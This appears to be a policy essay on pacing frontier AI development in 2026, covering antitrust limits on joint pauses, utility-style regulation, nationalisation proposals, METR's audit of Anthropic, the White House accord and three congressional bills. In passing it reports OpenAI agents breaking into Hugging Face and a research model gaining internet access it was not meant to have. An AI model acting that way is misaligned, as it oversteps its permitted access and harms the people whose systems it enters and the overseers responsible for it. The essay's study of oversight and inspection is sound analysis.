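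In the summer of 2026, AI developers began to ask publicly for a way to slow down together. In June, Anthropic said it expected to slow or pause its frontier work if other leading developers did the same and outsiders could verify it. In July, OpenAI revealed that its agents had broken into Hugging Face.

A week later, on 28 July, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) lists Dario Amodei of Anthropic and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta among the signatories. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the "technical and governance tools" for slowing automated AI research if that became necessary, but didn't ask any company to slow down yet. The signatories said no company could slow down alone because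 of "intense competitive pressure", according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*. Sam Altman said OpenAI had helped shape the wording.

On 12 September, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) went further and proposed three steps. First, each frontier developer would give outside evaluators the kind of access its own employees have, which Anthropic promised to do at once. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and on limits to the speed of progress. Finally, their governments would try to reach an understanding with authoritarian ones. Amodei wanted to make sure, without halting training, that developers took enough time to make their models safe and that outsiders confirmed it.

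Amodei acknowledged that some of the coordination between companies would be "legally challenging". He wrote that the government didn't have to take part in the discussions but would need to issue a narrow antitrust waiver for some of them.

Huamani (2026) reports in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* that Altman, Elon Musk of SpaceXAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind all publicly welcomed the proposals that day. Two days after the essay, according to Stan (2026) in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*, Altman said OpenAI would not wait for an exemption or a new law. A day later, Stan reports, OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, confirmed that the company had already been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks.

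According to *Zuckerberg's AI dissent is now an antitrust defence* (Constantin, 2026), Mark Zuckerberg of Meta refused to join, citing liability and competition. His refusal is one reason Hoffman (2026), in *An ‘AI OPEC’ is unlikely*, doubts that AI companies will form anything like the oil exporters' cartel. If the others slowed down, Meta and the Chinese developers would have time to catch up.

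On 18 September four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google. They want to represent subscribers across the country. They argue that the companies illegally agreed to slow down and that this makes subscriptions less valuable. They accept that each company may slow down on its own and, according to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026), don't object to companies asking the government for regulation.

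The plaintiffs say the companies made the agreement "in public". They rely on executives' statements and press reports, and have no leaked emails or secret witnesses. They treat Amodei's request for a waiver as evidence that the companies knew the risk, and Altman's refusal to wait as evidence of intent. By that reasoning, a company would be better off not asking for permission.

The public statements don't show what, if anything, the companies promised each other. An executive can praise an essay without agreeing to delay a product, and the weeks of joint work may have been about testing or security. Lehane's statement is probably the most useful to the plaintiffs because it concerns things the companies had done together.

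### Where a joint pause might fall

The plaintiffs are suing under section 1 of the Sherman Act, which prohibits agreements "in restraint of trade". Courts judge most agreements between competitors under the rule of reason, weighing the benefits to competition against the harm. But they condemn a few kinds of agreement per se, meaning without considering any justification. These include agreements to fix prices or limit output.

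Felstead (2026) points out in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* that a joint pause is formally an agreement to stop developing and releasing products, so a court could condemn it without examining its effects. The Supreme Court has made exceptions. In a 1984 case about televised college football, it judged the colleges' agreement by its effects because teams need some common rules to play each other, though it still struck the agreement down. AI developers can sell their models without any agreement, so they would have trouble using the same argument.

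The risk depends on how the pause works. Felstead discusses a proposal by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett in which a developer stops work on a model that fails a test for dangerous capabilities. Other developers hear about the failure and stop work on similar models until somebody has found a way to reduce the danger. There are several ways to arrange this:

| How the developers come to pause | Antitrust risk, in Felstead's view |
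|---|---|
| Each decides for itself | Low, because there is no agreement |
| Each signs a contract with the same auditor, which tests models and triggers pauses | Higher, because one company's failed test still stops another's product |
| They sign an agreement with each other | High, because a court could condemn it outright |
| A law orders them to pause | Very low, because obeying a law isn't a conspiracy |

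An effective pause needs firm commitments, a way to check them and penalties for breaking them. These would also help a plaintiff prove an agreement existed. In the race models, a company can safely stop only if it quickly learns that its rival has stopped too, so a pause vague enough to satisfy a lawyer might not be worth joining.

The companies could also lose under the rule of reason. An engineers' association once defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would lead to dangerous buildings. The Supreme Court rejected this as "a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". If developers paused for three months, their subscribers would wait that much longer for a better model, while most of the people protected by the pause might never have been customers. A court that considered only competition would count the subscribers' loss and leave out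 most of the pause's benefit.

Felstead thinks a court might be more lenient when the danger is catastrophic. But a company's lawyers must also consider years of litigation and damages of three times the harm. Suppose 10 million subscribers pay $20 a month, and a jury decides that a slowdown made a year of service worth 5% less. The harm is $12 each, or $120 million in total, so the damages are $360 million. OpenAI takes in that much in a little over three days. The actual figure could be far higher, but this suggests that damages alone might not deter the largest developers. They may worry more about a court order to stop cooperating, or about having to hand over internal documents.

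### Exemption, guidance or neither

In an earlier article for the legal website Lawfare, Felstead argued that legal uncertainty is enough to discourage cautious companies from useful safety work. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) gives joint testing and pooled resources as examples of what companies may be avoiding. The events of September are mixed evidence for this argument, because three of the companies had worked together for weeks without a waiver, but subscribers sued within days of learning about it. Congress could create safe harbours, which explicitly permit certain types of cooperation, or copy an existing exemption that lets companies share information about cyberattacks.

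Felstead suggests that the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) explain when they would judge a pause by its effects, but he does not want a general antitrust exemption for AI companies. The agencies had an opportunity to give this explanation, because in February 2026 they asked for comments on new guidance for competitors that work together. They had withdrawn their previous guidelines, from 2000, according to a submission from the Mercatus Center.

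Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the industry's request for an exemption "a ruse". They propose instead to put a structure around the companies' safety talks, as a stopgap until "real leadership arrives in Washington". Zephyr Teachout, in The Capitol Forum's *The AI Industry Wants Out of the Law* (2026), argues that AI companies want immunity from collusion law, their own regulator and freedom from state laws, and that each of these would put them further out of the law's reach.

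The companies' motives give the critics some support. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that commercial pressure makes AI more dangerous, but points out that Anthropic was winning the race it wanted to slow. A leader gains the most if everyone keeps their current position. Amodei wrote that coordination would give developers time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage". That is a good reason companies might accept a slowdown, but a cartel also protects its members' commercial advantage.

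Still, Amodei asked for much less than AT&T received. A waiver for certain conversations could expire after a year and exclude any discussion of prices, while the telephone mergers were permanent. The 1921 Act's weak point was its public-interest test, which the ICC applied one deal at a time and almost always found satisfied. If an agency had to approve each AI agreement under an equally broad test, it could easily do the same, and it would hear mostly from the companies.

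Antitrust specialists mostly prefer guidance to an exemption, judging by the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026), for which the Chamber put the question to its panel of experts in November. One warned of "a long history of industry collaborations setting anticompetitive standards under color of safety justifications". AT&T's ban on foreign attachments fits that description fairly well. Another feared that Congress would write rules that new technology soon made obsolete, whereas agencies can easily change their guidance. Several suggested that a company describe its plan to the Justice Department or the FTC and ask for an opinion before going ahead.

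The Chamber didn't name the experts it quoted or say how many there were, so this is only a rough guide to opinion. Companies can also learn from guidance what federal agencies intend to do, but subscribers and state attorneys general can still sue, a gap the experts' quoted answers don't address. Even a favourable letter from the Justice Department would not have prevented the September lawsuit.

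A government order would avoid the problem, and something like it has already happened. Nolan reports that Anthropic suspended access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for several weeks in 2026 to comply with export controls, and that officials made OpenAI delay the full release of GPT-5.6. Neither company needed to agree on anything with a competitor. But the administration acted with few published rules, so a developer could not tell in advance what would get a model stopped.

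### What companies did alone

In 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with extreme risks, published an open letter asking all developers to pause large training runs for six months. Tens of thousands of people signed it, but no developer paused. OpenAI did pause in 2026, after its own systems had caused trouble.

Altman said the Hugging Face break-in had forced OpenAI to pause training. On 18 August the company announced a two-week pause of some reinforcement learning, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules* (2026). After a research model later gained limited internet access, OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) reports that frontier training now runs without live internet access and that a central system can stop a model's output within 35 seconds of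 an order to halt.

OpenAI did not visibly lose its position because of these pauses, since GPT-6 Astra shared first place on Epoch AI's index in October. A developer can evidently stop for a week or two to fix a specific fault without falling behind. The slowdown Amodei has in mind would be a much larger sacrifice, since it might last a year or more.

Anthropic went somewhat further at the end of November. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) rejected a full halt to AI development as infeasible and undesirable, but announced several steps that Anthropic would take on its own. It delayed pretraining (the long first stage of training) of its next model by at least six weeks, until January, though no incident had prompted the delay. Anthropic also stopped releasing new frontier models to the general public until it had better filters against misuse, and said it would wait 14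 days before using each new frontier model for research on making AI more capable.

Forecasters at the AI Futures Project modeled the effect in *Reacting to Dario's 'We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2'* (2026). They estimated that the training delay postponed dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, or between one and two hours for each day that Anthropic waited.

Besides the time gained, Amodei's case for acting alone includes an argument that good practices spread because companies compete for staff. He describes asking new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices had persuaded them, and says those companies almost always became more interested in a practice after a few people had mentioned it. This is plausible for something like outside evaluators, which a competitor can copy without falling behind, but less plausible for a delay,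 because a competitor that doesn't copy it gets ahead.

How strongly the estimate of two to three days supports letting companies slow down together depends on why the number is so small. If the main reason is that other developers carry on, a joint delay could gain much more time. But Anthropic's smaller-scale research also continues while its big training run waits. If that research accounts for most of the progress, all the developers could put off their training runs for six weeks and gain far less than six weeks. An agreement would then have to limit research inside each company. Such a limit would be harder for an outsider to check than a limit on training runs, and harder to defend in court.

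## Proposals to regulate and inspect AI developers like utilities

A law could order a slowdown that competitors can't safely agree on themselves, and it could let inspectors check what happens inside each company. American lawmakers have long experience with one kind of law that does this, the public utility regulation that governed the Bell System. It typically requires the provider of an essential service to serve everyone, controls its prices, sets reliability standards and limits the other businesses it may enter. Sam Altman of OpenAI has described a future in which "intelligence is a utility like electricity or water", but he presumably wasn't calling for a commission to set OpenAI's prices.

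### Which parts of the AI industry resemble utilities

The legal scholar Sitaraman (2026), in *AI as a Public Utility*, explains how American lawmakers decided which businesses to regulate this way. They chose railways and telephones, but also grain elevators, slaughterhouses and blacksmiths who shod horses. They had no checklist, and mostly compared a business with others they already regulated. These businesses tended to share some features:

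- Other activities depend on them, as factories depend on electricity.
- They sell services rather than goods. A customer can't trade a service, which gives the provider power over the customer.
- Something limits competition, such as the cost of building a second network or the trouble of switching to another supplier.

Sitaraman asks which layers of the AI industry need utility-style regulation and which regulatory tools suit each layer. Of these layers, cloud computing most clearly has the features that utilities share.

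| Layer | Resemblance to a utility | Rules that might suit it |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | Few suppliers, but buyers can keep or resell the chips | Equal treatment of buyers |
| Cloud computing | A service that many businesses need, with three dominant suppliers | Duty to serve, equal treatment, reliability standards, separation from AI development |
| Closed models | A service with few suppliers at the frontier, but customers can often switch | Reliability standards, perhaps equal treatment |
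| Open-weight models | Anyone can keep and run a copy | Hardly any |
| Applications | Many competing suppliers | Hardly any |

An open-weight model is more like a good than a service. A company that has downloaded Kimi K3.1 Pro can run it for years whatever Moonshot does, so Moonshot has little of a utility's power over that company. A utility law would therefore probably cover closed models and leave out open-weight ones. This is a problem for safety, because developers can watch for misuse and stop it only when the model is closed.

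### What utility rules would do for safety

Most utility rules exist to make a service cheap, dependable and open to everyone. The purposes Sitaraman lists include fair prices, universal access and limits on the power of the very rich, but not protecting third parties from harm.

A duty to serve could make AI more dangerous, because an AI developer sometimes needs to turn away a customer who is planning an attack, whereas a telephone company carried calls for anyone who paid. Anthropic's Project Glasswing, which gave a strong hacking model only to selected organizations, would be hard to defend under a simple rule of equal treatment. But utility law traditionally forbids discrimination only between similar customers, so a regulator could let a developer treat a hospital's security team differently from an anonymous user. The developer would have to publish its criteria, which would make it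 harder to favour large customers and cite safety as the reason.

Reliability standards create a similar conflict. A utility has to keep its service running, but OpenAI built its emergency stop because switching a model off may be the safest thing to do. If hospitals come to depend on the model, stopping it could also hurt people. A regulator could require developers to plan for this, for example by keeping an older model ready for customers who can't go without service.

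Separating cloud computing from AI development looks more useful. Google rents out computers and builds Gemini, so it has a commercial reason to treat competing developers badly. A cloud company with no models of its own would have less reason to do so, and a regulator could more easily trust its reports about a customer's suspiciously large training run. But the cloud company would still lose revenue if it cut that customer off. Separation would also deprive Gemini's developers of the profits from Google's older businesses, which can pay for safety work in a bad year.

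The most useful part of utility law for regulating AI developers may be its accounting rules. Uniform accounts let regulators compare one Bell company with another. A regulator could likewise require all AI developers to report safety spending in the same categories, without controlling their prices.

### Price control and innovation

Goldstein and Salib object that rules on price and quality would slow innovation, because a developer needs the temporary profits from a better model to justify building it.

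Suppose a developer spends $2 billion on a new model. Half the time the model takes the lead and earns $5 billion above its running costs. The other half, a competitor releases something just as good and the model earns only $1 billion. On average, the developer gains

**0.5 × 5 + 0.5 × 1 − 2 = $1 billion**

Now suppose a commission limits the developer to recovering its $2 billion plus a 7% return, or $2.14 billion in all:

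**0.5 × 2.14 + 0.5 × 1 − 2 = −$0.43 billion**

Bell could accept a limit on its profits because its customers couldn't leave, so it was fairly sure of recovering its investment. An AI developer under the same rule would still risk losses in a bad year without being able to make up for them in a good one, so it wouldn't build the model. For the project to break even, the commission would have to allow a 50% return, which would be difficult to explain to the public.

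Goldstein and Salib's objection is therefore strong as long as the market stays competitive. Price control would slow every expensive project. Someone who thinks AI is developing too fast might still welcome that, but the slowed projects would include safer models that customers would gladly pay more for. Price control would also reduce the future profits a developer stands to lose after an accident, and banks seem to have taken more risks when their future profits shrank.

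A required safety test is also a rule about quality, and it would probably slow innovation somewhat. Whether the slowdown justifies rejecting the test depends on how much harm the test would prevent. Goldstein and Salib's argument can't settle this because they count faster innovation as the benefit.

### Public ownership

In August 2026, Schneier and Sanders proposed in *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them* that the government take over the two companies if investors abandoned them. They doubted that either could stay profitable, because a new model loses its value within months and competitors give away models that are nearly as good. The government would split each company in two. Research would continue in something like the national laboratories, overseen by Congress. The computing side would operate like a water or electricity utility, under local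 or regional ownership and strict pricing rules.

Investors haven't abandoned Anthropic, which sold shares at a valuation of $1.5 trillion three months later. OpenAI's large losses make its failure easier to imagine, though it could also find another buyer.

Public ownership could do more for safety than any price rule. Schneier and Sanders want the new agencies to limit training according to its costs and benefits to the public, and to make AI useful to society instead of trying to replace people with artificial general intelligence. The two laboratories would also no longer have to race each other.

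But Google, Meta and the Chinese developers would keep operating. Schneier and Sanders would set researchers' pay at civil service levels and let anyone dissatisfied leave. Many would presumably join the remaining private developers. Keeping up with those companies would be expensive. OpenAI's annualized costs in the third quarter of 2026 are about $94 billion, nearly half of the $200 billion that Congress spends each year on all research and development.

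Their argument about profits also weakens the safety case for government ownership. If AI models are commodities that anyone can get from several suppliers, owning two of the suppliers gives the government little control over how people use AI. The government would also be inspecting its own product. The Defense Department defended the Bell System partly because it relied on Bell for important work, and it would have an even stronger reason to protect a government-owned laboratory.

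### What METR saw at Anthropic

Inspection doesn't require price control or public ownership, and some already happens by agreement. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, has repeatedly reviewed Anthropic's reports on whether AI is speeding up the company's own research. METR (2026) found in May that a February report didn't adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey about the use of its model, and METR considered the survey weak evidence because of its small sample and the way it framed its questions.

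Anthropic let METR continue, and the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at the company from 12 August to 29 October, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They held about fifteen interviews with Anthropic staff and examined internal data on test scores, computing power, staff numbers and the use of AI. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of AI models, mostly to analyse the data.

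METR compared the current pace of improvement on well-specified tasks with the pace from March 2024 to October 2025:

| Method | Speed-up |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's version of Epoch AI's index of test scores | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| The same index under other choices of analysis | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Including models from all developers | 1.4 times |
| METR's overall judgement | About 2 times, but 1.3 or 3 would not be surprising |

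METR guessed that AI itself caused about 80% of the speed-up. It said the lower figure of 1.4 may be because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because other developers tune their models more closely to the tests.

Readers can't check most of the reasoning behind METR's overall judgement. Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information, and METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said the cuts were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". The reason is believable, since a competitor would like to know how Anthropic speeds up its research. But METR said that much of the removed evidence had several plausible interpretations, so other experts might have drawn different conclusions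 from it.

METR did keep the right to publish its main conclusions about risk, and to disclose that Anthropic had made cuts and whether its findings depended on the removed material. It also published a table showing which important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. Readers therefore know roughly how much is missing, which AT&T's subscribers didn't know about the research on answering machines.

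METR could also compare what Anthropic told the public with what it wrote privately. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes how the two differed. In its public report in August, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research a great deal, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, its central estimate was also just below two, and it thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low. But it added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". One of its indicators implied a factor of 1.97.

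The public statement was probably consistent with what Anthropic believed, but it left out how close the company thought it might be to the threshold. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the mid-July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Five days after METR published the review, Anthropic said in an amended securities filing that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress, based on what it expected from future models. METR's work may have contributed to that decision, but a company that sells shares to the public also has legal reasons to be careful about what it leaves out.

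METR learned all this with roughly half a year of one person's work. The FCC's review of AT&T's costs took about fifty people more than six years. METR had an easier task, since it studied a much narrower question and didn't have to defend its answer in a hearing. But the comparison suggests that a small team can learn a lot if the company cooperates.

A company can also stop cooperating. In a September letter to Senate leaders, the campaign group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026), Consumer Reports and other organizations wrote that voluntary commitments to transparency reach "only as far as tech companies will allow them to". They asked for mandatory, independent audits.

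### The White House accord

The Trump administration has so far preferred voluntary commitments. On 29 September it presented an accord with AI companies, and Vice President JD Vance praised the choice to work with them instead of regulating them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*). A few days later, President Trump named the director of national intelligence and the FTC chairman to lead an AI task force (Ruberry, 2026, *Trump unveils AI task force*).

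On 3 December the task force and the companies agreed on deadlines for four of the accord's main goals. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX are to have internal safety teams and outside auditors by 31 December. Stan (2026) reports in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that they also set January deadlines for control standards and reviews by their boards. But the accord is nonbinding, according to Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026).

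The companies had 28 days to hire their auditors, while METR needed eleven weeks to study one question at one developer. Meeting the December deadline can therefore show that a company has hired an auditor, but is unlikely to show that an audit has taken place. The auditors will also start before the control standards are ready, so they may at first have to choose their own criteria for checking a company.

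Each company would hire its own auditor. Companies also hire the accountants who check their financial statements, but the law requires those audits and punishes false statements to investors. An AI company could replace a strict auditor with a more lenient one. Bell's quality assurance group had some protection against this because the operating companies paid for it, not the manufacturer it checked. AI developers could copy that arrangement by paying into a common fund, with the government choosing the auditors and paying them from the fund.

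The government also tests some models itself. The Commerce Department announced new testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). The tests may show what a model can do, but a tester who sees only a finished model won't learn whether the company ignored its own safety staff.

### Three bills in Congress

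By early December 2026, members of Congress had put forward three serious bills on frontier AI. None is law. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, found that they share a basic design. A new regulator in the Commerce Department would oversee tests of advanced models, the government could block dangerous ones, and states could keep stronger laws. They differ on who does the testing and what happens before a release:

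| | FRONTIER Act | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main sponsors | Rep. Lori Trahan | Sen. Adam Schiff | Reps. Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy |
| Who tests models | Independent verification organizations | Independent verification organizations | Government evaluators inside the companies |
| Release | Government can block a dangerous model | Developer needs approval first | Government can block an unacceptably dangerous model |
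| Notable feature | No binding federal safety standards | A full licensing system | Tests before a company uses a model internally |

The MONITOR Act differs most from the other two bills if the regulator is slow. Its licensing system would require approval before a developer could sell a model, whereas the other bills would allow the sale unless the government blocked it in time. The FCC took seven years to decide about the Hush-A-Phone. Even a few months' delay in licensing could ruin a smaller developer whose model was about to become outdated, and the same delay under the other bills could let a dangerous model out. Hashim and colleagues think licensing would in effect formalize what the Trump administration already does. If so, the bill would at least give developers published rules.

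In *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (September 2026), Schiff called independent monitors inside AI companies one of the most promising suggestions and said a law should require them everywhere. The SAFE AI Act comes closest to this, since its evaluators would work inside the companies as government representatives.

This proposal is also the only one of the three that aims to control the pace of research. The regulator could make a company set and keep to "bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities", or on the resources it puts into developing new models, and require a certain level of human oversight. Hashim and colleagues believe this could amount to a ban on fully automated AI research. Blocking a release does not affect a model that a developer uses only to build its successor. Inspectors who see models before internal use could catch that problem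 much earlier.

The bill would hold developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against other people, which addresses harm to outsiders more directly than a price rule could. It would also create civil penalties and an emergency power to stop models that pose a serious and immediate danger, according to the Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026).

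That emergency power would take effect almost immediately, but most of the bill would not take effect for 18 months. If Anthropic kept improving its models at twice the earlier rate, it would make as much progress in those 18 months as it previously made in three years. Inspectors would then be examining models very different from the ones Congress had in mind.

The FRONTIER Act has already changed a good deal. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) describes the July version, which had Republican sponsors and would have set national standards for audits and incident reports. The think tank FAI explains that this version would have overridden new state laws on those subjects. Trahan's revised version leaves stronger state laws in place, but Jay Obernolte, the Republican who led the original, hasn't formally joined it. The SAFE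 AI Act has one Republican backer, Maloy, so any of these bills would need more support to become law.

### Whether a few developers are easier to watch

One argument for having few developers is that inspecting them takes fewer people. Keeping a permanent team the size of METR's at each of five developers would take about twelve people in total, while fifty developers would take 125. Even if a proper inspection took ten times as many staff, the government could afford it for five companies. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026), reviewing a proposed framework for frontier AI, noted that with roughly five frontier developers, government assessment could be faster and more independent than a new industry of private assessors. It also warned that a requirement to test before release is only as strong as the agency's ability to keep up with every new model.

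Competition also gives developers a reason for secrecy. Anthropic removed METR's evidence because other developers might use it. A monopoly could cite that reason only for foreign companies, and AT&T gave the FCC more than a million pages. But a monopoly can find other reasons for secrecy, and the FCC learned much less from those pages than it should have.

Having several developers helps inspectors in other ways. METR could calculate its figure of 1.4 only because other companies had also released models. Without that figure, it would not have known to ask why Anthropic's own index gave a higher number. Competitors also give the government information. MCI's complaints helped the Justice Department build its case against AT&T, and a developer that knows how a test can be cheated may be willing to explain how a rival did it. Three to five companies may be a fairly good number for this purpose,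 if they don't all agree on what to tell the regulator.

Frontier AI developers all have reason to influence their regulation. In October, Politico published a draft federal bill that Anthropic had been circulating to lawmakers. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, judged it much weaker than the then-current version of the FRONTIER Act and thought it might make it legally harder to prevent a dangerous release. Hashim wants strong regulation and would be quick to notice such weaknesses. Still, the draft is hard to reconcile with Amodei's public call for a government power to block dangerous models. A company with a few hundred employees would have struggled to write a federal bill and bring it to so many offices in Congress.

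Anthropic's draft doesn't seem to have set the terms of the legislation, though. Less than two months later, the three bills under consideration were all stronger than many people had expected. Legislators had also heard from safety groups and competing companies, and the summer's incidents had alarmed the public. AT&T fared better in 1934, when its president objected to competitive bidding and Congress left the matter for a later investigation.

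An inspector may also criticize a developer less in order to keep its access. METR is a small counterexample, since it criticized Anthropic's report in May and was working inside the company by August. But Anthropic has built its reputation on safety and may tolerate more criticism than other developers would. The task force has different conflicts of interest. The intelligence agencies may want to use the strongest models, and the FTC enforces competition law against some of the companies that its chairman is now working with.

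A law could give inspectors access to everything, including the evidence Anthropic removed, while letting companies keep real trade secrets out of public reports. The public would then have to trust the inspectors. The FCC's supervision of AT&T's spending was too weak to deserve telephone subscribers' trust, and they could learn this because GAO, the audit office of Congress, examined the FCC's work and published its findings. An AI regulator whose evidence is mostly secret would need similar outside auditors who can read the secret files and report whether the regulator is doing its job.
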